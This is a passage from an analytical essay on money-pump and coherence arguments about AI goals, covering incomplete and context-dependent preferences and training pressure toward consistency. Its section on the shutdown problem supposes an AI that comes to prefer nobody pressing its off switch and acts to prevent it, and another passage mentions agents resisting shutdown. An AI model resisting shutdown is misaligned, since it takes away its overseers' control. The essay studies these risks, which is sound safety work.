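When there is no uncertainty, an agent whose preferences contain no such loop avoids forcing pumps even if it takes each choice as it comes. Avoiding non-forcing pumps takes some planning. Petersen considers an agent that looks over the available plans, starts on an acceptable one and reconsiders at every step. Under Dynamic Strong Maximality, a plan that is acceptable at the start stays acceptable, and the agent never accepts one it would have rejected at the start. It therefore can't end up with a result worse than another it could have had.

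The same holds when chance events come between the choices, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. That condition fails if, for instance, someone has predicted the agent's later choice and already acted on the prediction. For such cases, Petersen proves that an agent that predicts its own later choices and plans around them also avoids pursuing dominated plans. Without the backward-looking tie-break, this agent could miss a sure gain even when it faced no uncertainty.

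The theorems cover decision problems of any finite size. They show that an agent can have gaps in its preferences and still never do worse, by those preferences, than it could have done. This contradicts step 2 of the argument for AI. The theorems don't show that a trained system would follow this rule, and some philosophers doubt that following it would be rational.

### Should past options count?

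The policy violates Decision-Tree Separability, the premise that only what an agent can still reach matters to its choice. Gustafsson made this his main objection in an online exchange with Thornley. When the collector chooses between the album and the egg minus a dollar, she can no longer get the original egg. She prefers neither remaining option to the other, so Gustafsson asked what reason she has to refuse the egg minus a dollar. He didn't doubt that she could remember the original egg, but he thought it should no longer concern her.

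Philosophers say that an agent chooses resolutely when it follows a plan only because it adopted the plan earlier. Gustafsson distinguishes several versions of resolute choice and rejects them all. An agent could carry out its plan even though it now prefers to do something else, but he thinks that is irrational, because its preferences already include everything it cares about. It could change its preferences to fit the plan, but having to abandon preferences to escape exploitation counts against them. It could make itself unable to deviate, but the original problem didn't include that option, which might also have drawbacks. Or it could care about keeping to plans or not being pumped for their own sake, which Gustafsson compares to caring about sunk costs.

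Thornley's policy belongs to a milder version, which Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach and which says to follow your plan as long as you don't prefer to deviate. Gustafsson admits that this approach doesn't require anyone to act against a preference, and that his pump for completeness would fail if rationality demanded it. He objects that deviating doesn't seem irrational either. This objection is much weaker than the one he can make about circular preferences. To keep his contract for free in the Upfront Money Pump, the candidate has to turn down something he prefers, whereas the collector only has to choose a particular option when she has no preference.

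For a forecast about AI, it doesn't much matter whether an agent has a reason for how it chooses between options it can't rank. It has to pick somehow, and it can use a record of what it has turned down as well as it can use a coin flip. Gustafsson replied that he saw no reason why separability, and the consequentialism he takes to go with it, would be less plausible for artificial agents than for others. But that isn't evidence about how trained systems will choose between such options.

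He made a better point when he observed that wanting to avoid money pumps doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to choose the policy over completing its preferences, because either would avoid these pumps equally well. But by the same reasoning, it doesn't favor completing them either, so the choice would have to depend on some other consideration. One participant in the forum debate suggested that agents with complete preferences are often simpler, since they don't need a special rule.

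### Two people, one pizza

Another argument for completion, meant to supply such a consideration, comes from John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher who had once argued the opposite. In his earlier essay *Why Subagents?*, he described an agent that keeps whichever pizza it already has, anchovy or mushroom, and saw nothing wrong with it. He argued that any unexploitable system with incomplete preferences behaves like a committee of utility maximizers, each with a veto. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute then persuaded him that such committees have a reason to change. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) set out the argument in *Why Not Subagents?*, using themselves as the committee.

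John and David have to share a pizza. Their utilities are:

| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David will get, say, three chances to trade whatever pizza they have for another chosen at random, and either can veto a trade. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any trade from anchovy to pepperoni. So as a pair they have a gap between anchovy and mushroom, and it remains when mushroom is improved to pepperoni, just as the collector's gap remains when a dollar is added.

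Before any offers arrive, John and David can sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on trading mushroom for anchovy and David gives up his on trading anchovy for pepperoni. Together they now rank all five pizzas, from best to worst, as sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. If both kinds of trade come up equally often, the anchovy they gain in one cancels the anchovy they lose in the other, so they end up with less mushroom and more pepperoni.

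The trades might not come up equally often. If the pair had far more chances to move from anchovy to pepperoni, David would keep losing his favourite of the middle three and get little in return. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by choosing at random which vetoes to remove. Raising the chance that John loses his veto makes the pair end up with anchovy more often, and raising the chance that David loses his makes them end up with it less often. Both effects are gradual, so some pair of probabilities leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged. Suppose the contract then moves ten percentage points of probability from mushroom to pepperoni. David's expected utility rises by 0.1 × (2 − 1) = 0.1, and John's by 0.1 × (3 − 2) = 0.1.

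The argument applies whenever a system prefers B to A but can't rank C against either of them. If no three options are related like this, the system can sort its options into tiers, treat those within a tier as equal and rank the tiers, which amounts to having a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that these gaps in a system's preferences are unstable, because the system could do better by its original preferences if it committed to filling them, and it will have an incentive to continue until none are left.

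Wentworth and Lorell presented this as an intuitive argument and pointed out several problems with it themselves. John and David might disagree about which offers are likely, and then there may be no pair of probabilities that suits them both. It is also odd that John and David plan carefully when they sign the contract but, when they trade, never accept a worse pizza in order to swap it for a better one later. Wentworth and Lorell suggested that this could still be realistic for a system that doesn't look ahead, if a designer, evolution or a training process sets its preferences in advance.

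### Looking ahead instead of signing a contract

Thornley's reply focused on that short-sightedness. John and David do badly because they veto any trade that makes either of them worse off at that moment, and a committee with gaps could use a different rule. He suggested the Caprice Rule, under which an agent doesn't make a series of trades if another available series does at least as well on every one of its utility functions and better on at least one. Otherwise, it picks arbitrarily. If John and David can see that mushroom will lead to anchovy and then to pepperoni, they won't stay with mushroom under this rule. They get the benefit of the contract without signing one, and their gaps remain. If they can't foresee the trade to pepperoni, they won't know they have missed anything, so the loss won't prompt them to change.

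Wentworth answered that real agents fall between these cases. John and David might plan ahead and still not know, when someone offers them anchovy, whether they'll be offered pepperoni later. Thornley replied that they should then treat accepting the anchovy as a gamble, with some chance of pepperoni later, and compare that gamble with keeping the mushroom. They take the gamble if they prefer it, and if they can't rank the two options, neither choice is a mistake.

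Another participant found this too lenient. Taking the anchovy, and then the pepperoni if it comes, might give John and David something they prefer to mushroom, and it will never give them something they like less. Shouldn't they prefer it? Thornley replied that any agent with gaps that always reasoned this way would end up with circular preferences. The egg and the album show why. Take the following four options, with one coin toss deciding the result of each gamble:

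| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Album | Album |
| 2 | Album minus $1 | Egg plus $1 |
| 3 | Egg | Egg |
| 4 | Egg minus $1 | Album plus $1 |

Option 1 is better than option 2 if the coin lands heads, and the collector can't rank them if it lands tails. Option 2 is better than option 3 on tails, and she can't rank them on heads. In the same way, option 3 beats option 4, and option 4 beats option 1. If she always preferred the option that might turn out better and couldn't turn out worse, her preferences would form a cycle, and a trader could force her to pay.

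*Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* finds the same kind of conflict using a weaker principle, that you shouldn't disprefer an option that never does worse than another. It argues that any plausible decision theory for agents with gaps must either give up this principle or violate transitivity, and that the money pump for transitivity is more serious than the one for completeness. An agent with gaps therefore has good reason to accept some choices that look like missed opportunities. Someone who counts every such missed opportunity as a loss will still see gaps as a disadvantage, but that standard is stricter than avoiding dominated strategies, which is the only standard step 2 uses.

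Thornley granted that a far-sighted designer might complete a short-sighted agent's preferences, and called this a result worth having. But that differs from the traditional claim that an advanced agent will notice its own losses and fix them. He added that the designer has to think some situations are more likely than others. Suppose a short-sighted agent picks A with probability p and B otherwise. Half the time, if it picks A, it misses an improved A that it could have reached through B. The other half, if it picks B, it misses an improved B. Its chance of missing out is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 whatever p is, so making it always pick A, or always B, doesn't help. A designer who wanted the agent to have gaps in its preferences could also leave them in.

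### Does the agent act as if its preferences were complete?

Even if an agent keeps its preference gaps, it might eventually behave just like an agent with complete preferences, because each use of Thornley's policy rules out some of its future choices. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern.

It matters to these writers because of the shutdown problem, which is how to design a useful AI that neither resists nor tries to cause its own shutdown. Thornley had proposed giving the AI a preferential gap between outcomes where people press its off switch and outcomes where they don't, so that it wouldn't give anything up to get one rather than the other. Researchers have since trained agents to have such gaps. The proposal fails if following a sensible policy closes the gap.

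Petersen answers, in a section written with Eric Chen, with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Both are five metres away, in different directions. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict that it will end up there, but this doesn't mean that it prefers hay to water, because it picked its plan arbitrarily.

In a comment on Petersen's article, Wentworth said that for shutdown purposes he didn't care whether an option was mandatory or merely the one the agent chose. An agent that arbitrarily picks a plan in which nobody presses the switch, and then works to keep it that way, is as much a problem as one that wanted this from the start. In his view, Petersen had only moved the trammelling to the moment when the agent picks its plan.

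Petersen replied that the difference shows up in behaviour, though not in a single choice. Suppose the collector has to choose between the egg, the egg plus a dollar and the album. She will take either the improved egg or the album, and an observer might conclude that she is indifferent between those two. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the album would make her choose it every time. If she has a gap instead, she might still take the improved egg. In Thornley's example, an agent trades A for B, trades B back for A, and then refuses to swap A for an improved B. His rule allows this, but no agent with complete preferences would do it. Such an agent would make the first two trades only if it were indifferent between A and B, and it would then have to accept the improved B.

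In that example, the agent's choices narrow because it can't choose the ordinary B after refusing the improved B. If it is later offered A or the ordinary B, it has to take A. Thornley accepts that if this went on long enough, the agent would behave as though its preferences were complete. But for every pair of options it can't rank, it would first have to turn down something better than one of the two, which might take a very long time or never happen.

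Petersen also proved that the narrowing is limited when an agent discovers further choices it had not foreseen. If no new options appear, its choices stay as open as before. If new options do appear, some narrowing can occur, but it is never complete. When the agent can compare options only within separate groups, at least one option from each group stays open. The collector would come to insist on the best egg or the best album she had seen, but the rule would never make her choose eggs over albums. These results do not cover some cases, including those where the unforeseen choices also involve chance events.

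So a competent agent needn't end up acting as if its preferences were complete. But Wentworth is right that a gap in an AI's preferences doesn't by itself make the AI safe to switch off. A far-sighted agent may move to an option it can't compare with its present one on the way to a better one, and Dynamic Strong Maximality allows this. Petersen agreed that the gap isn't enough and that the rest of Thornley's proposal has to rule out interference with the switch.

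### If the contract goes through

If Wentworth and Lorell are right that capable systems complete their preferences, this could matter a great deal in particular cases. An AI that used to have a preference gap about its off switch might now prefer that nobody press it, and be willing to give something up to prevent that. But the money-pump argument about AI also claims that a system with complete preferences will want ever more resources, and the pizza contract doesn't support that claim.

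Both before and after the contract, John and David agree that sausage is best, cheese is worst, and pepperoni is better than mushroom. The contract only adds a place for anchovy, between pepperoni and mushroom. The list still has five pizzas, and neither of them has come to want a second pizza or a larger one. Their personal utilities don't change and still stop at 4. Wentworth and Lorell build the joint utility function by numbering the tiers in order, so with five pizzas in five tiers, it runs only from 1 to 5.

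If John and David had wanted as many pizzas as possible, their utilities would have reflected that before they signed the contract, and the contract would have preserved it. In the example, they want one good pizza. Once they have sausage, they turn down every further trade, with or without the contract.

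## Preferences that change with context

John and David like the same pizzas every day. Other agents' preferences change with context. These agents can rank any two options, so their preferences have no gaps, but the ranking depends on where they are, what else they could choose or how someone describes the choice. According to *Disengaging liberalism from rationality*, behavioural economists have been finding this in people since the late 1970s, often in response to details with no apparent bearing on anyone's interests. Some writers expect the same of AI. The forum post *Is strong coherence anti-natural* argues that intelligent systems in the real world learn rules of thumb that become active in particular contexts, rather than fixed final goals.

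If step 2 of the argument were right, a trader could exploit any agent whose preferences change with context. Some of these agents do lose money to traders, but others are only paying for things they want.

### Situation, menu and wording

Some preferences depend on the situation. Many people prefer coffee to tea in the morning and tea to coffee at night, which is sensible if coffee keeps them awake.

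Some preferences are menu-dependent, meaning that they change with the options available. Gustafsson describes a traveller who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. But if his only options are staying at home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because staying would make him a coward. Similarly, if a diner always orders the second-cheapest wine and the restaurant adds a new cheapest bottle, he switches to the wine that used to be the cheapest.

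Preferences can also depend on wording. In *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Collins quotes the economist Robert Sugden on a patient called Thomas, who is deciding whether to have an operation. Thomas wants it when his doctor emphasizes the benefits but not when she emphasizes the risks, although she gives him the same information both times. Sugden points out that Thomas's opinion about what would be better for him shifts too, so his doctor can't use that opinion to decide which wording is right.

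Coffee has different effects at night than in the morning, and staying at home may be cowardly on one occasion and not on another. But Thomas's operation is the same no matter how his doctor describes it.

### Ten trips to work and back

Suppose an agent prefers A to B at work and B to A at home, and will pay 1 unit for each switch. It starts at home with B. Every morning it pays to swap B for A, and every evening it pays to swap back. After ten round trips it is back home with B and has lost 20 units.

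This looks like the dean's trick with the three contracts, but it might not be. Say A is a pair of smart shoes, B is a pair of slippers, and the agent rents whichever it wants from a shop that charges 1 unit per exchange. What the agent gets for its 20 units depends on how much it values wearing the right pair for half a day:

| Value of the right pair, per half-day | Switch every time | Keep the slippers |
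|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 20 × 3 − 20 = 40 | 10 × 3 = 30 |
| 1.5 units | 20 × 1.5 − 20 = 10 | 10 × 1.5 = 15 |

If a day in smart shoes is worth 3 units to the agent, switching leaves it better off, even after it has paid 20 units in total. If the day is worth only 1.5 units, each swap still looks worthwhile, because the agent pays 1 unit and gets 1.5. But a day in smart shoes costs 2 units, since the agent will pay again in the evening to get its slippers back. By its own standards, it would have been 5 units better off staying in slippers. The loss comes from failing to think as far ahead as the evening, not from the agent's preferences.

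Now suppose A and B are charities. The agent has told its bank to send one donation at the end of the month, and it pays 1 unit each time it changes the recipient. It favours A at work and B at home, and the month ends while it is at home. After ten round trips, it has paid 20 units and the donation goes to B, as it would have if the agent had left the instruction alone. Since the donation goes to B either way, the agent would rather have kept the 20 units, even at work, where it wishes the donation had gone to A. It is worse off on both rankings, so we can call this a loss without deciding which ranking shows what it really wants. The same test works for Thomas if someone charges him for changing his mind.

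### Two ways to stop paying

One repair is to write the context into the outcome. In place of "shoes" and "slippers", the agent has four outcomes: shoes at work, slippers at work, shoes at home and slippers at home. Its preferences over these four don't change as it moves around, and an ordinary utility function represents them:

U = 3 × (half-days in the right pair) − (fees paid)

The agent's score over ten days can't exceed 60, so it is bounded. The agent could reach 60 by getting a free pair of shoes to leave at the office and a free pair of slippers to leave at home. A third pair would add nothing to its score. The agent's preferences are the same as before, and only their description has changed.

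This works less well for the donation, because we would have to say that the agent cares where it was when it last changed the instruction, which would be strange. A better fix is a plan that covers both contexts.

Looking ahead does part of the job. If the agent knows in the morning that it will switch back to B in the evening, paying for A only means giving to B with 2 units less, so it doesn't bother. But suppose the month ends while it is at work. On its last evening at home, with the instruction set to B, it can foresee that the next morning it will pay 1 unit to switch to A. A trader offers to lock the instruction for 1 unit. At home the agent would rather give to B and be 1 unit poorer than give to A and be 1 unit poorer, so it buys the lock. Yet it could have given to B for free, by refusing the lock and then refusing to switch. This is a forcing pump, and it works on an agent that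 sees everything coming. (People buy locks like this too, such as apps that keep them off social media during working hours.)

Economists have studied the problem as one of changing tastes. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* finds that a consumer whose tastes change is in general open to a money pump, but that the problem is less severe if a single utility function can replace the changing ones. In one of its cases, the consumer gives extra weight to the present. The single function that results is a compromise between the consumer's tastes, giving the present less weight than the consumer originally did but more than textbook discounting at a constant rate would.

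The agent with the donation could make a similar compromise. On the train between home and work, it could decide to split the money equally, or to favour A and B in alternate months, and then leave the instruction alone. It would sometimes have to refuse a switch that it preferred at that moment, which Gustafsson considers irrational. In the forum discussion *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, one participant also objected that giving an agent a memory may stop the pump but leaves open whether we should describe the agent as having a preference ordering at all. For a forecast, though, it matters more that the plan works, and it settles where the donation goes without making the agent want to give more.

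### The robot that only twitches

The drawback of including context in the outcome is that the axioms don't limit how much we can include. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), AI researcher Richard Ngo gives the example of a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If an outcome is a city, the traveller's preferences are circular. If an outcome is a whole history of the universe, the traveller may simply like histories that contain a round trip, just as people pay to ride a roller coaster that ends where it started.

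Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had pushed this to its limit. Take any agent and write down what it would do after every possible history. Then define a utility function that gives 1 point whenever the agent takes action *a* after history *h*, if *a* is what it would in fact do after *h*, and 0 points otherwise. The agent scores a point at every step, and nothing that behaves differently can score as many. So every agent maximizes the expected value of some utility function. (If the agent can break down, the definition needs a small change: after the first wrong action, the score has to stay at zero for good. Otherwise the agent might do better by skipping an action that was going to destroy it.)

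Shah's example is a robot that only twitches, such as a random number generator wired to some motors. It is an expected-utility maximizer under this definition, because some utility function gives the highest score to whatever it does, even breaking tomorrow. No one can exploit it, since it's hard to say what would count as a loss for it. A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible might gather resources, resist being switched off or build a spaceship, because it can't twitch if it breaks. Shah's robot isn't trying to twitch, so it won't do any of these things.

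Shah concluded that we learn almost nothing from step 4 by itself. If every possible system is an expected-utility maximizer, knowing that a future AI will be one doesn't help us predict what it will do. He supported this with another thought experiment, about a universe without chance in which an AI can foresee everything. An argument that AI is dangerous should work just as well there as here. But without chance, most of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms have nothing to apply to, and the theorem shows little more than that the AI ranks outcomes in a consistent order. It would be surprising if that were enough to make the AI dangerous.

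Shah expected people to build AI systems that pursue goals, but he objected to deriving this from the theorem. He thought the real reasons were what people want from AI and how they train it. Grace replied that conflicting preferences inside a system can push it to change, even when its outward behaviour fits some utility function. Other researchers have treated the freedom to define utility over actions as a possible way to design safer AI.

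### Limits on fine description

Coherence can't rule anything out unless we specify which outcomes count as different. Gustafsson has to specify this too, because otherwise the candidate with circular preferences has an easy defence. He could say that he prefers contract B to "A minus $20, when I could have had A for free", and so refuse the dean's first offer.

Gustafsson counts two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires you to be indifferent between them. He thinks it is irrational to care about being pumped for its own sake, so adding "when I could have had A for free" to an outcome's description doesn't make it a different outcome, and the candidate's defence fails.

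The rule also handles the traveller's case. His choices fit an ordinary ranking: home without cowardice, then Rome, then mountaineering, then home as a coward. Suppose he also prefers mountaineering to staying home *when the only alternative is Rome*. His preferences now form a cycle, but it seems harmless because nobody can offer him that choice. If mountaineering were on offer, Rome would no longer be the only alternative to home. Gustafsson replies that the traveller may reasonably care about the cowardice but not about which options are available. Under the rule, "home when the only alternative is Rome" is the same outcome as "home without cowardice". Someone could offer him a choice between that and mountaineering, so the pump works.

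If you can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar in your coffee and two, or between two and three, the rule seems to treat all three cups as the same, even though you can tell one lump from three. Gustafsson responds to this technical worry by saying that you can tell the first two cups apart indirectly, because the one-lump cup tastes different from the three-lump cup and the two-lump cup doesn't.

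The larger difficulty is that the rule depends on judgements about what it is reasonable to care about, which Gustafsson accepts goes beyond a purely formal theory of choice. These judgements don't help much in forecasting an AI's goals, because training could produce a system that cares about things Gustafsson thinks it shouldn't. If an AI cared about never being pumped, he could call it irrational, but the money pump would still fail.

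A participant in the debate about Shah's argument suggested a limit that suits forecasting better: two histories count as the same outcome unless some process that shapes agents, such as evolution or training, is likely to treat them differently. No developer cares which random sequence of twitches the robot performs, so all such sequences count as one outcome, and no utility function can favour the one that actually happened. This gives coherence some content, but Ngo replied that if we rely on facts about which goals developers and training will produce, the coherence argument doesn't add much to those facts.

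### What Ngo thinks is missing

Ngo looked for a level of description at which the claim "advanced AI will look coherent" is both true and informative. Whole histories are too detailed, as the twitching robot shows. The obvious alternative is a snapshot of the world at one moment.

Some ordinary goals can't be defined in terms of snapshots. Suppose you want to write a book so good that at least one person reads it every year for a thousand years. No snapshot can show whether you succeeded, because the records may be lost or forged. Shah gave Ngo another example, a musician who wants to play a great song all the way through. She wouldn't be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing that she had played the rest. People who care about keeping promises or acting honestly care about how an outcome came about as well as the outcome itself.

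Snapshots also have the opposite problem, because no two are exactly the same. The traveller comes back to San Francisco a little older, perhaps sunburnt, and with new memories. If those differences count, she never returned to where she started, and there was no circle. People usually ignore such differences. For example, most people would call it inconsistent to turn down an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, even though the second time you also get the memory of having refused. But no theorem requires an agent to ignore these differences.

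So the claim about coherence has to mean coherence in terms of the features that people find important. Ngo argued that the standard arguments no longer apply once we add this restriction. He thought it would be better to stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and talk instead about "goal-directedness", which is at least openly a matter of judgement. He later noted that he was no longer confident in his two definitions, but he stood by the main point.

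In a later exchange, Ngo compared expected utility to a video game character's health points. Health points are related to real health, and one could prove theorems about them, but a doctor would struggle to design an artificial liver by trying to maximize its health points. He thinks we need an account of what it would mean for a real system, with its particular concepts and habits, to maximize expected utility before we need a stronger argument that AI systems will do so.

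I find this persuasive as a criticism of step 4, but it doesn't make exploitation imaginary.

 The agent with the donation loses 20 units on any sensible description of its outcomes.

### Inconsistent and still invulnerable

Shah's robot escapes exploitation because it has no recognisable preferences. An older result in economics covers agents that do trade. In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) examined whether money pumps justify the usual consistency conditions on behaviour. They formally defined invulnerability to money pumps and added a requirement of "maximal opportunism", which, as the name suggests, concerns taking the opportunities that trade offers. They showed that behaviour can meet both requirements without satisfying any of the usual consistency conditions.

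A simple rule illustrates how an agent can have inconsistent preferences and still be safe from money pumps. Suppose the agent with the donation refuses to pay for anything it has already given up. At work it pays 1 unit to switch from B to A. At home it would like to switch back, but it has already given up B, so it leaves the instruction unchanged. Its choices still depend on where it is and what it did before, and no single ranking of A and B explains them. But it pays at most one fee, and in return the donation goes to the charity it favours at work.

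Cubitt and Sugden also identified two further conditions that, together with maximal opportunism, imply that an agent chooses according to a single ordering and obeys the sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence. The consistency therefore comes partly from those extra conditions, and a forecaster would need a reason to expect AI systems to meet them. This result covers all the standard conditions, whereas Petersen's theorems concerned only gaps in preferences.

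### Which learned goals are exposed

A trader can money-pump an agent with context-dependent preferences only if several conditions hold at once. The agent's context has to change back and forth, preferably when the trader chooses. The agent has to keep what it buys in one context when it moves to the next, and it has to pay with something it values in both contexts. It must also lack a plan or memory that would stop it from paying repeatedly.

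Many learned goals don't meet these conditions. A coding assistant might prefer short comments when working for one user and long comments for another. It carries nothing between jobs that a trader could buy and sell back, and each user gets the comments they wanted. Similarly, a delivery robot in a corridor might want to reach the lift and, once inside the lift, want to reach the front door. It delivers the parcel by the same route as a robot that wanted to reach the front door from the start.

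Preferences that depend on which options are offered are easier to exploit. If a purchasing system always buys the middle of three price levels, a seller can withdraw the cheapest product and add a very expensive one, and the system will then buy what used to be the most expensive product. This isn't necessarily a money pump, because the system may not have had the option of getting the same product for free. But the seller controls the options, and the system's owner still pays more than necessary.

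A trader has the greatest advantage when an agent's preferences depend on wording, because changing a description costs him almost nothing and gives the agent nothing. Suppose an AI system values an investment more when it is described as having a 90% chance of success than a 10% chance of failure. The trader can sell the investment to the system under the first description, buy it back for less under the second, and repeat. Researchers have measured wording effects in language models, so this is a practical concern, at least for systems that can spend money.

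How much a trader can take also depends on whether he has rivals. In *The opportunity criterion*, Sugden modelled an economy in which rational traders compete to profit from consumers whose preferences may be unstable or incoherent, and concluded that the overall effects of money pumps can be benign. If one trader charges 1 unit for each switch, another can charge less, and the price falls towards the cost of providing the switch, but an agent that deals with a single trader doesn't have this protection.

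The system that misprices investments could protect itself by converting every offer into a standard form that lists the chances of both success and failure before deciding what to pay. It would then value the same investment the same way every time. This change would give it no new reason to want a larger portfolio.

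## How much pressure exploitation puts on a learned goal

A system that misprices an investment whenever a trader rewords the offer could protect itself but might not. Step 3 of the argument is that sufficiently capable agents don't stay exploitable. This is true only if something notices the weakness, treats it as a problem and has the power to fix it.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives four conditions for an agent to change itself to avoid exploitation. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if it lies in how all its preferences fit together. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to be worth the agent's attention, and the prospect of loss must make it want to be more consistent. It must also be able to alter its own preferences. A developer could make the change instead, but developers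 mainly want a system's preferences to match their own, so they would make it only as coherent as they are.

### The case for a real force

Grace, that article's main author, argued in her reply to Shah that this pressure exists. In her example, an assistant bot signs its owner up for a gym at $5 a week. It accepts a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for a membership no better than the original $5 one.

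If the bot actually prefers better memberships and prefers keeping money, but weighs the two differently in each comparison, then it is giving away money it would rather keep. Grace thinks this gives it a reason to change, even though an observer can always invent a taste that explains its behaviour, such as a liking for prices with a larger sum of prime factors. She compares two parked cars. The couple in the first is happy sitting there, while the couple in the second can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. We expect the second car to drive off eventually.

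Grace expects a reformed agent to resemble its old self with fewer conflicts. If an agent is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it will more likely settle on twelve than develop an unrelated desire. She thinks reform generally makes agents more goal-directed because they waste less effort. Two people who keep swapping the driver's seat because they want to go to different places, for example, won't get far toward either. She doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because nobody knows how strong the pressure to reform is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to reform and still choose inconsistently in Allais's puzzle.

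Wentworth gives a reason to expect this pressure to matter in practice. He thinks coherence is informative only when measured against a resource such as money or energy. If someone pays $3 to trade anchovy pizza for pepperoni, pepperoni for mushroom and mushroom for anchovy, then either they have no utility function over toppings or they don't care about having more money. Money and energy help with so many goals that a system that wastes them will usually achieve less of its own. Almost any process that favours capable systems will therefore tend to penalize visible waste.

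This is a good reason to take step 3 seriously, but it only explains why an agent that already prefers more money would stop wasting it, not why an agent would have that preference.

### What training can detect

Training changes a system in response to a score, so it can target an inconsistency only if the inconsistency comes up in training and lowers the score. If a delivery robot loses points for using fuel and sometimes drives in circles, training will probably stop it. Circular preferences among three contracts that no one ever offers the robot would not affect its score. Bales suggests that systems may approximate expected-utility maximization mainly in situations like the ones they trained in.

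The pressure also depends on which other agents share the environment. *Agency and Coherence* describes a hypothetical population of self-copying agents with random reflexes, some of which turn situation A into B, B into C, and C back into A. In a lifeless environment, these agents fall into traps only by chance. Once coherent agents exist, they look for the others' weaknesses and exploit them. Most machine-learning models train alone, so they face the weaker pressure of chance traps.

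Even competition can favour a little incoherence if it saves time. A commenter on the essay compared a coherent agent with one that takes 1% less time per step but makes a mistake on 1% of its steps. The faster agent's chance of completing *n* steps without a mistake is 0.99ⁿ, which stays above one half for up to 68 steps. On tasks no longer than that, it therefore wins more often than not, unless the coherent agent can exploit its mistakes.

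Training can even reward an inconsistency. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proves this for language models' degrees of belief. Suppose people who say a bridge is safe wrote 70% of the formal training text on the subject, and people who deny it wrote 70% of the informal text. A model that predicts this text perfectly will put the chance that the bridge is safe at 70% when asked formally and 30% when asked in slang. A trader can sell the model a bet that pays £1 if the bridge is safe for 70p in formal English, buy it back for 30p in slang, and make 40p whether or not the bridge is safe.

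Each answer correctly predicts what people write in that style. The usual training objective never compares the two answers, so more data and larger models won't remove the gap. Training has also not removed circular preferences so far. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports significant violations of transitivity for every model and dataset tested, more than random noise around a single ranking could produce.

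### Developers, customers and rivals

Developers and customers respond to costs, complaints and lost business, so they can catch waste that the training score leaves out. This only works if the losses are large enough to notice and someone can trace them to the system's preferences. Competitors may also displace a wasteful system without anyone finding out why it was wasteful.

Bales doubts that this pressure makes preferences fully consistent, and gives company boards as an example. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Under majority voting, the board's preferences are circular, even if each member's are consistent. Companies compete ruthlessly, yet many of their boards still decide by majority vote. Presumably either few people manage to exploit this, or majority voting has benefits that outweigh the losses.

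To run a money pump, someone has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the means. If an AI's preferences are circular only about a rare mineral, a trader without the mineral can't exploit them. Chance events can sometimes lead an agent through a losing series of choices without any trader, but Bales thinks this justifies only limited protection.

Satisfying the axioms also doesn't protect an agent from the usual kinds of exploitation. Fraudsters lie, investors profit from knowing more than the other side, and governments make threats, all of which work on a perfect expected-utility maximizer. A developer with a limited budget might do better to teach a trading system about the stock market than to look for cycles in its preferences.

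Small inconsistencies may cost little even when someone exploits them. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates the largest sure loss for a system whose present probabilities differ from those it expects to have after learning something. If D is the greatest difference between the two for any event, a trader can take at most D/(1 + D) of the system's initial wealth. That is just under 1% for a difference of one percentage point and about 9% for a difference of ten.

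Often there is also no money for an exploiter to take. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) calculated the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the stock forecasts of 15 language models. It ranged from about 0.2% to 20% of the amount staked. But no one can trade at the models' stated probabilities, so no one collects this profit and the models' developers don't lose it.

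### The agent revising itself

An agent with the foresight that Omohundro relied on could remove inconsistencies that training and customers never reveal. But it would still have to find each inconsistency and decide that fixing it is worth the effort.

Some inconsistencies are hard to avoid. Yudkowsky's taxi-loop essay on Arbital, *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, gives an example from mathematics. Let A be a theorem and B a lemma that makes A much easier to prove. An agent may give a lower probability when asked about A alone than when asked about A and B together, because the second question reminds it of the lemma. But A and B together can't be more likely than A alone. To avoid every such mistake, the agent would need to think of every useful lemma in advance.

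Choosing consistently can also take too much computation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a result by the economist Modibo Camara that for many utility functions, no practical amount of computation yields choices that satisfy the axioms. An agent with such a function can approximate it and accept some inconsistency. Or it can satisfy the axioms and stop even approximating what it originally wanted, but avoiding a loss of a few cents would be a strange reason to do that.

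Greater intelligence might make consistency harder as well as easier. Bales mentions evidence that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms. This may be because a more intelligent agent notices finer differences and forms preferences about them, so it has more preferences to keep consistent.

An agent can also protect itself from money pumps without satisfying the axioms. If it refuses every trade, it can't lose money in a pump, even if its preferences are circular. It will also miss good trades, but a narrower rule, such as refusing to pay for anything it gave up earlier in the day, would block most loops while sacrificing much less. To push such an agent all the way to the axioms, something would have to penalize it for missed gains as well as losses. That pressure comes from whatever makes the gains worth having, and it is stronger for some goals than for others.

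### Bales's weaker conclusion

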